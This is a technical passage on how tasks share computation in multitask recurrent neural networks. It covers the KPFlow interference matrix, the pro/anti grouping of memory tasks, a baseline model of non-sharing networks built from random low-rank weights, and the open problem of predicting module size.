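The simplicity bias explains why tasks share, but not which tasks will end up most alike. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, approached this by working out how a training step for one task changes the network's activity in another. They write the change in activity from one step of gradient descent as

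$$\delta \mathbf{z} = -\,\mathcal{P}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{P}^{*}(\mathrm{Err})$$

On the right side, the operator $\mathcal{P}^{*}$ first carries the error, Err, backwards through time to show how earlier activity contributed to it. $\mathcal{K}$ then converts this into weight changes, and those into changes in how the activity moves at each moment. Finally, $\mathcal{P}$ carries the changes in activity forward through the trial.

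$\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{P}^{*}$ act on each trial separately, so tasks can affect one another only through $\mathcal{K}$. In a simple recurrent network, how strongly one moment affects another through $\mathcal{K}$ depends on how similar the inputs and the units' activities are at those moments. Tasks with similar inputs and activity therefore influence each other's learning more.

With two tasks, the change in task 1's activity has two parts, $\delta \mathbf{z}_{11}$ from its own errors and $\delta \mathbf{z}_{12}$ from the errors in task 2. The interference matrix compares their directions:

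$$M_{ij} = \frac{\langle \delta \mathbf{z}_{ii},\, \delta \mathbf{z}_{ij} \rangle}{\|\delta \mathbf{z}_{ii}\|\,\|\delta \mathbf{z}_{ij}\|}$$

An entry of 1 means task j's errors push task i's activity in the same direction as task i's own errors do, and an entry of −1 means they push it in the opposite direction.

Hazelden and colleagues trained 20 gated recurrent networks on MemoryPro, MemoryAnti, DelayPro and DelayAnti. The rule input switched off after the start of each trial, unlike in the 15-task networks. During training, they measured the cosine similarity between network activity on every pair of tasks, using the same stimuli for both.

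Early in training, the networks' activity was more similar between tasks with the same timing. Later, it became more similar between tasks with the same response rule, pairing MemoryPro with DelayPro and MemoryAnti with DelayAnti. This switch happened around training step 1,250 in an example network, and at about the same stage in all 20 networks. The interference matrix, summed over the training steps so far, was more consistent with grouping by response rule from the beginning, before that grouping appeared in the activity similarities.

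At the start of training, the outputs are close to zero, so the error depends mainly on the target. For a stimulus at 90°, the target is 90° in both pro tasks and 270° in both anti tasks. If the four tasks begin with similar activity, errors in MemoryPro and DelayPro change the weights in the same direction, while errors in MemoryPro and MemoryAnti change them in opposite directions. This simplified case suggests that tasks will group by response rule rather than by timing, which could not be determined from the original table of subtasks.

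MemoryPro and MemoryAnti may share as much machinery as MemoryPro and DelayPro, despite the pro/anti grouping. In the two-task network of Driscoll and colleagues, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti stored the response direction on the same ring, so the same stimulus would put their activity at opposite points. If the ring were centred at zero, their cosine similarity would be −1 even though they shared the whole ring. Comparing trials with the same response direction instead of the same stimulus would show how much of the grouping comes from this effect. Hazelden and colleagues themselves caution that cosine similarity indicates aligned activity, not necessarily reuse of fixed points.

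The early prediction is impressively consistent, but it only distinguishes between two groupings of one set of four tasks. It also requires measurements from the network during training, so it cannot be made from the task definitions alone. When the researchers varied the scale of the initial weights from 0 to 10, the pro/anti grouping appeared consistently below 6. At larger scales, the tasks were more aligned overall but in a less predictable pattern. The interference matrix therefore predicts which tasks will become similar under suitable starting conditions, but not how many units or weights they will share.

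### A network with no shared computations

Sharing is easier to interpret with a comparison case in which tasks have no computation in common. Theorists can construct such a network directly, without training, by adding together a separate set of weights for each task:

$$W_{rec} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} D_\mu \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{m}_{\mu r}\,\mathbf{n}_{\mu r}^{\top}$$

Here P is the number of tasks, and $D_\mu$ sets the strength of task μ. The vectors $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{n}$ are random and independent across tasks, but related within each task in a way that produces the required dynamics. Each task has R dimensions of its own.

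Almost every entry in these vectors is nonzero, so nearly every unit takes part in every task. The overlap in units is therefore close to 100%, even though the tasks share no computation. Their subspaces are nearly perpendicular, with an expected overlap of only 2/1,000, or 0.002, for 1,000 units and two dimensions per task.

The tasks can still interfere with one another if the units saturate. Strong activity in one task pushes units towards the flat parts of their activation function, which weakens the feedback for all tasks. For example, a task whose feedback has a strength of 1.5 can sustain its activity when the units' average slope is 1. If another task reduces the slope to 0.6, the effective strength falls to 0.9, and the activity dies away. The strongest task therefore suppresses the others, and increasing a task's $D_\mu$ can select it. When there are many tasks relative to the number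 of units, small chance overlaps between subspaces add up and can make the activity chaotic.

The amount of overlap in this model comes from an assumption about the random vectors, not from what the tasks require. The model is most useful as a baseline for trained networks. Subspace overlap well above R/N needs an explanation, which could be a shared computation or shared inputs and outputs.

### The missing quantity is module size

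None of these theories, including those from 2025 and 2026, derives the exact overlap between two tasks, meaning how many components serve only the first task, how many serve only the second, and how many serve both.

The way tasks share weights seems consistent enough for such a theory to predict. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, independently trained feedforward networks showed the same pattern of weight signatures across layers, which suggests that the tasks and training conditions largely determine it. Groups of weights that served several rules preserved performance on those rules better than on others.

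The range-based theory does not predict module size because it allows units to be duplicated without penalty. With a fixed penalty for every active unit, replacing one unit with two would increase the total penalty. Each module would then have a minimum workable size, and a theory could compare the number of units needed for one shared memory with the number needed for two private ones. Suppose that a memory needs 20 units, and that sharing it between two tasks requires 5 more to route each task's signals correctly. Sharing would need 25 units and duplication 40, so the network should share. If routing needed 25 units, sharing would need 45, so the network should duplicate the memory and the predicted overlap would fall to zero. To make this prediction for MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the theory would have to derive the sizes of the memory and the routing from the tasks' accuracy requirements,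 noise and delays.
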